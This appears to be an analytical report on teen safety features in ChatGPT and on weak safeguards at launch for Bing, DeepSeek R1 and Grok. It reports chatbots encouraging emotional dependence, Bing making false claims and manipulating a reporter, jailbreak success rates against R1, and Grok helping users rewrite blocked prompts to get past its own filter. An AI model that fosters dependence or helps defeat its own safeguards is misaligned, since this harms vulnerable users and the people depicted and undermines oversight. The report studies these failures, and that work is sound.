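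OpenAI's system seems to need a lot of evidence before it switches an account to teen mode. Testers at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds to discuss puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, during and after school hours. The nonprofit's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that none of the accounts switched, even though ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13.

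OpenAI says it uses more than one factor to decide a user's age and applies some protections in the meantime, according to The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning*. A single statement of age is weak evidence because an adult may be joking, and a week may be too short for the model to assess a new account. But these testers gave many other clues to their age, and OpenAI has not published error rates that would show how long a real 13-year-old stays in the adult version.

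### Responding to distress

Since September 2025, ChatGPT has been able to route conversations to OpenAI's reasoning models when it detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI said these models apply safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). They are also slower and need more computing, whereas Claude Fable 5's filters sent flagged requests to a weaker model. The router fails when it doesn't recognise distress, which may happen if a teenager asks how to hide weight loss from a parent but never mentions an eating disorder.

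A crisis referral points the user to a hotline, a doctor or a therapist. Giving one takes almost no computing, but the chatbot has to detect when one is needed. Someone in danger may get no help if referrals are too rare, and users may stop reading them if they appear in every sad conversation.

OpenAI may alert parents who have linked their account to their teenager's when its systems flag a conversation about suicide, self-harm, violence or disordered eating. A full-time employee reviews the conversation first, and the company aims to send the alert within an hour, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also notified linked parents when a teenager breaks its rules on violence, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*. A similar optional feature lets adults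 name a friend or relative for OpenAI to contact, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

Human review prevents some false alarms but requires staff. Suppose five million teenagers had linked accounts and 0.15% of them showed signs of suicidal intent each week. That would be 7,500 cases a week, or about 45 an hour. If the classifier flagged ten conversations for every real case and each review took ten minutes, OpenAI would need about 75 reviewers on duty at all times. It could afford them, but a more sensitive classifier would require many more.

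Alerts don't help teenagers whose accounts aren't linked to a parent's, and a teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. On the day OpenAI announced its new teen mode, Robbie Torney and Jenny Radesky wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. An alert can also endanger a teenager whose parent is abusive, so a company can't make alerts safe simply by sending more of them.

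Limits on romantic role-play address a slower kind of harm, in which a user becomes attached to the chatbot. They work best on explicit requests and are harder to enforce when a user gradually starts treating the chatbot as a partner without ever asking for a romance.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work better in short exchanges. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it may give an answer that violates its rules, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade".

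The post does not explain the mechanism in detail, but there are some likely causes. A model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so hundreds of messages in an intimate or conspiratorial tone can outweigh what it learned in training. If developers train and test a model mostly on short exchanges, they also have less evidence of how it behaves after three hours. A classifier that examines messages one at a time can miss a danger that is clear only from the pattern across messages.

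Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened. OpenAI expected its updated GPT-5 to be 95% reliable in longer conversations, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*. If each sensitive reply independently had a 95% chance of being acceptable, a conversation with 30 such replies would have a 79% chance of containing at least one bad one. Failures are probably not independent, since one bad reply makes the next more likely. Fewer conversations would then contain a bad reply, but those that did would tend to contain more of them.

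That October 2025 update raised the share of acceptable replies from 27% to 92% on prompts about psychosis and from 77% to 91% on prompts about suicide, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. These figures probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the older version was bound to score poorly.

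In 2026 OpenAI added safety summaries, which are short notes to the model about worrying things a user said earlier. OpenAI reported that they improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some misdescribed what the user had said.

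### From the first lawsuits to product changes

Most of these protections are recent. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, was the first company to face a prominent lawsuit over a teenager's death, and OpenAI later faced similar claims.

| Date | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | The mother of a 14-year-old sues. The company announces suicide-prevention pop-ups and stricter settings for minors. |
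| December 2024 | Character.AI | Two more families sue. The company announces a separate model for teenagers. |
| August 2025 | Meta | Reuters reveals internal chatbot guidelines. Meta deletes a passage and restricts what its chatbots discuss with teenagers. |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sue. |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | The company introduces routing and parental controls. |
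| November 2025 | Character.AI | The company ends open-ended chat for under-18s. |
| January 2026 | Meta | The company says it will suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters. |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | The company introduces age prediction. |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | The company launches ChatGPT for Teens. |

Meta's chatbot guidelines are unusual because they explicitly allowed chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Reuters, which reported on the document on August 14, 2025, said it was more than 200 pages long and that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, called the examples erroneous and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Two weeks later, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or romance with teenagers.

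Reuters also reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had scolded managers for introducing digital companions too cautiously and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. If so, concern about the chatbots' appeal influenced their safeguards. The report doesn't show that Zuckerberg knew about the passage on children.

Character.AI made the most drastic change, ending open-ended chat for minors with less than a month's notice and limiting them to two hours a day in the meantime. The company said under-18s were less than 10% of its users, so it lost much less from the ban than a service for teenagers would have. Seven months earlier, Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) had concluded that no one under 18 should use such companions.

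These changes mostly followed lawsuits and news reports, often within weeks. That doesn't prove the pressure caused them, and OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* described its September 2025 plans as work already under way. But the timing gives little sign that companies were competing to offer the safest chatbot. Common Sense Media (2025) reported in November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI consistently failed to recognise mental health conditions that affect young people, so parents could not have avoided the problem by switching between them.

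At the same time, OpenAI was planning to allow verified adults to have erotic conversations. Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that the change would come in December, writing that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now relax its rules. OpenAI postponed the feature into 2026, and the Financial Times reported in March that the company had put the plan on hold indefinitely.

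The plan gave age prediction a commercial purpose as well as a protective one, because a company that can reliably separate adults from minors can sell adults a more permissive product. The plan also made mistakes more serious, since a 13-year-old misclassified as an adult would have access to the erotic material.

### What ChatGPT for Teens promised

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, while it faced a string of lawsuits over harm to young people, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). A month earlier, the company had argued in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) that keeping teenagers away from AI until adulthood would leave them less prepared to use it.

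In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI announced a new mode that applies automatically to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. The company promised stronger default protections on self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content, plus reminders to take breaks. Parents with linked accounts could set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and would now receive alerts about eating disorders. Study Mode would use questions to guide students through homework, and parents could schedule Study Hours when it would be on by default.

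OpenAI updated the under-18 part of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. With minors, ChatGPT should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had already begun testing ChatGPT, so it could compare the product before and after the launch. It used more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each of two rounds, which ran from July 13 to August 17 and from August 25 to September 28. The institute published its results on October 7 and rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

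The institute has ties to OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation helps fund it, and OpenAI reviewed a draft for factual errors but had no say over the findings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). Common Sense Media (2026) had also joined OpenAI in January to support a California ballot measure on children and AI. But the group campaigns for stricter rules, so evidence that voluntary safeguards fail helps its case.

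### The dispute over parental alerts

Testers created more than a dozen new free accounts and linked each to a parent account to find out what triggers an alert. They posed as four teenagers in crisis: one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders. Conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent account received an alert, although every conversation included explicit statements about the crisis.

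The institute's longer tests of how ChatGPT handles mental health did trigger alerts. Before the launch, one account sent 990 prompts, and psychiatrists had judged 541 of them serious enough to call for a crisis resource. Two alerts arrived, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, another account sent 450 prompts, 251 of them serious, and again triggered two alerts. Both arrived within an hour, which suggests that alerts had become faster, though the evidence is slim.

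The institute concluded that alerts depend on weeks of accumulated history rather than on the severity of what a teenager says. OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have finished before parental controls were fully active. It said linked accounts need about three hours before alerts work, a requirement it added to its help pages after reviewing the draft. The Indian Express's *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that the company attributed the delay to security and scale. OpenAI told Engadget that a technical issue may also have held up messages. A month later, it repeated its objection in a statement to Marketplace for *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026).

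The activation delay would explain much of the pattern. Accounts with a long history had also been linked for longer than the new ones, so the test can't easily separate the effect of the delay from the effect of history. The new accounts were also free, while the post-launch alerts came from a paid one. One of those alerts arrived on August 28, three days into the second round, which does not fit well with a need for weeks of history unless testers had used the account earlier.

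The delay can't explain everything, however. The institute checked its records and found that some of the new accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alerts, but it did not report how many. A fault or a slow review could account for two or three such accounts, but ten would mean the alerts have a serious problem. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how often its systems flag explicit disclosures and how long the alerts take.

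Even if OpenAI is entirely right, parents did not know about the three-hour gap. The eating-disorder alerts also did not start until September 10, more than three weeks after OpenAI announced them.

### Fewer hotline referrals after launch

The tests of crisis referrals measured only what ChatGPT wrote to the teenager, so OpenAI's objection about linking does not affect them. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers ran these prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after the launch.

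| Share of replies that… | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Suggested a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Gave at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals, about 20 prompts, is less likely to be chance. The share of replies naming a hotline fell most for depression, from 63% to 3%. It fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use.

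A chatbot that names fewer hotlines is not always worse. Khaleej Times reported that Stanford psychiatrists who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in 2025 praised GPT-5 for giving advice suited to a particular condition instead of a generic hotline number. The institute's clinicians found much of what ChatGPT for Teens wrote clinically sound, and it sometimes referred people too readily, offering a crisis resource for 27 of 30 ADHD prompts that needed none. But leaving out a hotline more often when a 13-year-old talks about suicide is difficult to defend.

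ChatGPT also asked fewer questions. The share of its replies to serious prompts that contained one fell from nearly all before the launch to 13% afterward. The earlier questions often checked whether the user was in immediate danger. Replies became about half as long but harder to read, with the reading level on matched prompts rising from roughly eighth to tenth grade.

The comparison can't show that teen mode caused these changes, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. The institute also did not measure how closely its raters agreed. According to The News International, OpenAI says its own data show that under-18s saw more hotline resources during the period. Both findings could be true, since test prompts differ from what teenagers usually write, but OpenAI has not published its data.

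The results were better for outright refusals. ChatGPT for Teens generally did not provide self-harm methods or plans for restricting food, and it refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual role-play. This suggests progress since August 2025, when researchers collected dangerous replies, though the two tests used different prompts. Training a model to withhold a dangerous answer is easier than training it to recognise that someone needs help.

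### Limits that a teenager can get around

The limits on relationships were less reliable than the refusals. ChatGPT declined when a tester wrote "I want to kiss you", but when asked "Are you cheating on me?" it played along as the tester's partner. It told testers its favourite colour and what it liked doing with people. When one tester said that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to it, ChatGPT acknowledged the concern and then wrote, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

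Controls on time and homework were easy to avoid. During Study Hours, ChatGPT adds "@study" to a student's message, and a student who deletes that word gets the ordinary chatbot. Changing the device's time zone gets around Quiet Hours. In 80 trials with Study Mode off, ChatGPT showed a homework reminder 91% of the time but completed the assignment every time, up from about 80% of the time before the launch.

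Torney of Common Sense Media told Engadget that OpenAI had explained its homework design as a way to add a little friction while leaving teenagers some choice. That is a reasonable aim for a 17-year-old who wants to study. The design also carries less risk of losing users than refusing to help would, because a student whom ChatGPT refuses can paste the assignment into another chatbot. Nothing public shows that this influenced OpenAI's decision.

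### What safety measures do to use

Protecting people in distress can mean reducing how much they use a chatbot, because what keeps someone talking can also harm them. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the study does not prove that heavy use caused these outcomes.

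The study led safety researchers at OpenAI to propose suggesting a break to people in very long sessions. According to an excerpt from the New York Times investigation on the MIT Media Lab's website, the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small. The idea lapsed for months until reports emerged of severe effects on users. The employees did not say it lapsed because OpenAI wanted to protect its usage figures.

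By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for OpenAI, and the sycophantic version of GPT-4o did well on it in testing. OpenAI says it pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but a person may also return every day because a chatbot flatters them or because they have no one else to talk to.

The most direct evidence of commercial pressure dates from October 2025, two months after OpenAI introduced the less flattering GPT-5. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the New York Times. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

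The message shows that OpenAI's managers saw a conflict between a safer personality and growth while they felt threatened by rivals, but not that they removed a safeguard to meet the target. That same month, OpenAI released its update for users in distress, but also let customers choose a friendlier personality and announced the plan for adult content.

There is no published figure for how much the safety changes reduced usage. In *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, varunprajan quotes Times reporter Kashmir Hill as writing that the safer chatbot came with a trade-off of "less usage", but gives no numbers. Lower usage could also have other causes. Google's Gemini app grew from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million by that autumn (Fortune, 2025), and might have drawn people away from ChatGPT whatever ChatGPT's personality. ChatGPT still grew from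 800 million weekly users to 1.2 billion over the following year, though a safer personality may have slowed that growth.

Few people were firmly attached to GPT-4o's personality. When OpenAI retired the model in February 2026, many of its fans protested that the newer model was cold. The company said 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. That share understates the model's appeal, because by then only paying customers could select it in ChatGPT.

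Safeguards that apply only in a crisis probably reduce usage very little. If every user who showed signs of suicidal intent left, ChatGPT would lose about 0.15% of its users, a small fraction of the 5% increase OpenAI wanted. The safety summaries have even less effect on usage, since OpenAI's tests found no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without them. A company under competitive pressure therefore has much less to gain from weakening a hotline referral than from giving its chatbot a warmer, more agreeable personality, which affects every conversation and can worsen some vulnerable users' condition.

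Teenagers bring in little money directly. According to its help pages, OpenAI does not show them advertisements, so it loses some advertising income, probably less than $2 a year, on each free user it correctly identifies as a minor. Teenagers matter more as future customers, so any chatbot company has a reason to form their habits early.

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break. Of those who do, over 80% made at least one request related to learning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026), but one such request is little evidence of how they spent the rest of the session.

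The company also said that in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager paused or stopped within five minutes. Without a comparison group, no one can tell how many would have stopped anyway. The reminders seem to be rare. Common Sense Media's testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages, and none in three-hour sessions split across several chats. In one long conversation about disordered eating with a tester posing as a teenager, ChatGPT's only interruption was a request to rate the app on the App Store.

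## Launches with weak or missing safeguards

Most protections for teenagers came after lawsuits, when the chatbots were already widely used. Safeguards were also late or weak in Microsoft's Bing, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok. There is more evidence about why in these cases, because outsiders tested the products, employees talked to reporters and two US states have sued Grok's owner.

### Bing and the long conversation

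Microsoft announced its Bing chatbot on February 7, 2023, a day after Google announced Bard. The Bing chatbot combined web search with an early version of GPT-4, so people on Bing's waiting list were using the model before OpenAI had finished its six months of safety work.

According to *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of early incidents, the chatbot soon told a journalist from The Verge that it had controlled its developers' webcams. It also told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he and his wife did not love each other.

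Bing launched with safeguards but no tight limit on the length of a conversation. Microsoft (2023) wrote that before the release it had adopted "state-of-the-art methods" to identify, measure and mitigate harms, and the system included classifiers. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, the company said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model and provoke answers outside its "designed tone". It had not fully foreseen that people would use a search tool for social entertainment.

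In the first week, 71% of users gave Bing's AI answers a thumbs-up, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft* (2023), and some chats ran for more than two hours. The high overall rating did little to reveal a fault that appeared only in some conversations, as was also the case with ChatGPT's sycophantic update two years later.

About a week and a half into the public preview, Microsoft limited users to five messages per session. Starting a new session removes the earlier text that caused the model to go wrong. The limit was quick to introduce, but it cut off every harmless long conversation, and Microsoft said from the start that it planned to raise the limit. According to its preview notes, Microsoft soon raised it to six, added a counter and let users choose between more precise and more creative answers.

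Microsoft was open about competing with Google. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the launch that "the race starts today" and told The Verge he wanted people to know "that we made them dance". These remarks help explain the timing, but they don't show that anyone at Microsoft asked for a message limit or longer tests and was turned down. Microsoft's explanation that it had not expected such long chats is believable but incomplete. In November 2022, a user in India had already complained on a Microsoft support forum about rude replies from a chatbot called Sydney, Microsoft's internal name for the Bing chatbot.

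### GPT-4 in India without a safety review

OpenAI had a Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but the precedent was a concern because people who skip a review for a low-risk model may also skip it for a riskier one.

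Microsoft had largely conceded the facts in 2024, when the New York Times first reported on the tests. A spokesman denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4, then confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version of it.

Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's board that three variants of ChatGPT had been through the safety board when only one had, according to Courthouse News. She testified in a lawsuit brought against OpenAI by Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, and Musk's lawyers chose to present her testimony.

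In the published accounts, neither witness explained why the reviews were missed. Search engines routinely test changes on a small share of users, and someone at Microsoft may have treated GPT-4 as another such test. The episode is therefore better evidence of weak control over a partner than of competitive pressure. OpenAI's board could delay OpenAI's own products, but it had less control over Microsoft, which had access to the model and its own launch schedule.

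### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 in January 2025 as an open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a reportedly much lower training cost. Within two weeks, researchers at the network equipment company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tested whether R1 would refuse harmful requests. They ran 50 randomly chosen prompts from HarmBench, a public set of such requests, through an automated jailbreaking program. Cisco reported that R1 blocked none of them. According to Fortune (2025), its answers included cybercrime instructions and recipes for chemical concoctions.

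SecurityWeek reported that the same attack succeeded 26% of the time against o1 and between 36% and 96% of the time against the other models. The 96% rate was for Llama 3.1 405B from Meta, a far richer company than DeepSeek. R1 did worst, at 100%, but on 50 prompts that is only two more successful attacks than against Llama, a difference that could easily be chance.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". If so, this would be a fairly direct effect of competition, because DeepSeek would have saved money on safety to match the leading companies' models. But Cisco's researchers measured refusals rather than spending, and Meta's result shows that a large budget did not guarantee strong safeguards. Promptfoo, a firm that tests AI models, also found that R1 refused about 85% of 1,360 prompts on subjects that are politically sensitive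 in China. DeepSeek could evidently make its model refuse requests when the Chinese authorities gave it a strong enough reason.

In a September 2025 paper in Nature, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the company's own service screens conversations with a separate risk control system. They rated the model's safety as moderate without that system and much better with it. People who download the weights don't get the system.

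The model itself seems to have improved less. Later that month the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of R1-0528, an updated version from May. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Cisco had used different prompts, so the drop from 100% to 94% is weak evidence of improvement, and the updated model was still easy to jailbreak.

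### Grok's troubles in 2025

Musk founded xAI in 2023, years after its main competitors started, and marketed its chatbot, Grok, partly on having fewer restrictions. Grok's "Unhinged Mode" was meant to give "objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive" answers, according to the company's help page, quoted in Fortune (2025).

Several of Grok's failures that year came from its system prompt. In February, users found that the prompt told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's chief engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said the company reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, and promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing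 them without review.

In July, Grok praised Hitler in public posts on X, the social network that xAI owns. xAI said an update that was live for about 16 hours had made the chatbot echo users' extremist posts. The company removed the update and apologised. In the same week, it launched Grok 4 without a model card, which most rivals publish.

xAI fixed each of these faults within hours or days. What it lacked was a reliable check on changes before they reached users, and the July failure came less than two months after it had promised better review. Error explains any one of these incidents reasonably well, but it is a weaker explanation for the series. Competition does not explain them well either. No customer was asking for an instruction to protect Musk's reputation, and the July behaviour fits better with Musk's wish for a chatbot less "woke" than its rivals.

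### The image editor on X

The most damaging case began with Grok Imagine, an image and video generator that xAI released in summer 2025 with a "spicy mode" for nudity. On August 15, fifteen groups asked officials to investigate it, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). Grok Imagine was then part of a separate app, which made it somewhat harder to use photographs of real people.

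In December xAI built the editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photo a stranger had posted, and Grok would publish the result. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, citing interviews and internal documents, reported in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that staff on X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. One person who worked on the image generator had seen requests to "undress" people since the spring and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them.

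X's existing filters were little help. Platforms usually find child sexual abuse material by comparing each upload with a database of known illegal images, which does not include newly generated ones.

xAI had also set itself a harder problem than its rivals had. Most large developers block sexual images altogether, Virginia argues in its lawsuit. A filter with that job only has to recognise nudity or a sexual pose. Musk wanted Grok to allow partial nudity of imaginary adults, which means that the filter must also judge whether the person is real and whether the person is an adult. It needs to be much more accurate, yet Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent", according to Head Topics' *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*.

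Requests to Grok for revealing images were already spreading over Christmas. Computer Weekly (2026) reported that AI Forensics, a research group, examined images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1 and found that 53% showed people in "minimal attire". On December 31 Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and use rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok published more than 4.4 million images in nine days, 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

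Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 1.8 million of those images were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated about three million sexualised images, but it also counted images of men and children and covered two more days. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 found in a random sample of 20,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, so the order of magnitude is secure.

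### Slow restrictions and slower investigations

X first acted on January 8, when it limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying users. The British prime minister's office said this merely turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service", according to The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*. By January 8, Grok had been publishing about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day for more than a week, according to Conger and colleagues' lower estimate.

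Newswav reported that in the middle of the month, X said it would block everyone, including subscribers, from using Grok on X to depict real people in bikinis or underwear where this was illegal. Grok's public account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the separate Grok app and website stayed open for private use. Reuters tested the new limits in early February and found that Grok still made sexualised pictures of people even when told they had not consented, according to The Straits Times' *Virginia, Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX* (2026).

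Some faults apparently remain. Virginia says its investigators used Grok to make such images from ordinary photos shortly before the state sued on November 23. It also says that when a filter blocked a request, Grok listed the words that had triggered the filter and wrote new prompts that worked (Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026)). If that is right, xAI had added a filter on wording without training the chatbot not to help users make the images the filter was meant to block.

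Governments reacted within days, but few have reached a decision. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok. California's attorney general gave xAI five days to report what it was doing (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*). The British regulator, Ofcom, opened a case against X on January 12 but decided three weeks later that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The case was still open in October, by then narrowed to illegal content (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

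The European Commission began its own investigation on January 26 and has not finished it. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X had already filed three yearly risk reports under EU law, and none of them mentioned Grok as a risk. One report classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item".

### Competition, conviction or neglect

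Musk blamed "adversarial hacking" for unexpected images and said in January that he knew of no naked underage ones. The company, which SpaceX bought in February and renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, blames "bad actors" who found ways around its protections. Some users surely did, but hacking does not explain why the system complies with 90% of requests to put a woman in a bikini, which take no skill to make.

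Neglect is a better explanation. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI's team for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Vergnolle finds this hard to reconcile with Grok's estimated 83.5 million monthly users, although the ratio of users to staff is less damning than it sounds. If OpenAI had 40 people in similar jobs for its 800 million weekly users, each would have covered 20 million, compared with 28 million for each of three people at xAI. But a team that small cannot properly examine chat, companions, images and video all at once.

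X's staff saw the danger and told managers, although they sometimes struggled to work out which xAI team to contact. Small teams do not explain why these warnings were ignored, because more safety staff would have helped only if someone had been willing to listen to them.

The remaining explanations are Musk's convictions and xAI's position in the market, which are hard to separate. Musk had argued for fewer restrictions long before Grok's image editor existed, and might have released it even without competitors. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that he was shown in court this spring to have called OpenAI's safety team "jackasses".

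Former employees told Siddiqui and colleagues that during 2025, while pressing to make Grok more popular, Musk repeatedly championed "user active seconds" in meetings. This measures how long people spend with the chatbot, which a company does not need to track just because it dislikes censorship. One of Grok's new companions had instructions to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's "undivided adoration". Over the same months, xAI loosened its rules on sexual material, and Grok was dozens of places below ChatGPT in the app rankings.

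Virginia's lawsuit alleges that Musk personally pushed staff to loosen the limits on Grok Imagine as xAI trailed its rivals, and that the company removed standard safeguards to promote a "lagging product". These claims are unproven, and the lawsuit is only partly independent evidence because its account of the safety team closely matches earlier Washington Post reporting. But Musk conceded at the OpenAI trial that running an AI company for profit creates "some safety risk" and that this applied to xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

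On this evidence, competition probably contributed to the weak safeguards on Grok's image editor, but it did not make them inevitable, because OpenAI and Google were competing at least as hard and kept stricter limits on pictures of real people. A company that is behind can try to win customers by offering what the leaders refuse to, and Musk's views made that an attractive way to catch up. Anthropic was also behind in early 2023, yet it had held Claude back for most of a year.

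The companies all had some warning before the worst of the trouble or soon after launch, but their responses varied a good deal.

| Launch | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot | Complaint from India, November 2022 | Message limit about a week and a half after launch |
| DeepSeek R1 | Cisco's test, January 2025 | Filters around DeepSeek's own service; model still easy to jailbreak in September |
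| Grok's system prompt | Hidden instruction found, February 2025 | Quick reversals, but new failures in May and July |
| Grok image editing on X | Staff warnings and a public complaint, 2025 | Paywall after eight days of mass use, wider limits in mid-January |

Microsoft introduced Bing's limit quickly, partly because the limit was crude and because the chatbot's odd replies embarrassed the company. Most of the people in Grok's pictures had not asked for them, so a user could be satisfied with a product that was harming someone else.

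### Whether anyone paid for it

Published figures show no sign that customers turned away from any of the three companies. Microsoft said in March 2023 that Bing had passed 100 million daily users. DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps a week after R1 came out. The governments that restricted the app soon afterwards mostly cited privacy and security rather than its tendency to answer harmful questions.

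Grok grew during the scandal. Its average daily downloads from January 1 to 19 were 72% higher than in the same period of December, and it entered Apple's top ten. X's head of product reported that the network had its highest engagement ever over four days in early January. Virginia alleges that the paywall raised X's revenue from mobile purchases by 18% in a single day. Curiosity or the new year may explain some of this growth, and the figures don't show how many people stayed. Still, a manager watching them would have seen no commercial reason to hurry.

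Any real penalty will have to come from the courts. SpaceX faces lawsuits from Virginia and Oregon, and more than a dozen from people who say Grok made sexual images of them. Virginia can ask for up to $2,500 for each wilful violation and Oregon for up to $25,000. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the totals depend on what counts as one violation. In Virginia, the maximum would be $25,000 if the court counted ten misleading statements, but about $2.5 billion if it counted each of the 986,624 downloads of the Grok app in the state.

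## What system cards and release notes show and leave out

Much of the evidence about Grok's safeguards came from former employees, outside testers and state investigators. Few chatbots attract that much scrutiny, so for most of them the public has to rely on the company's own system cards and release notes.

The format goes back to 2018, when researchers proposed the model card, a short document explaining what a model is for and how to use it responsibly. Meta later argued for system cards, reasoning that risk arises in the whole product. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes this history and warns that the lack of a common format confuses customers who want to compare products. The names also do little to clarify what each document covers. Google calls its documents model cards, and Anthropic's system cards mostly concern the model.

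### Three recent examples

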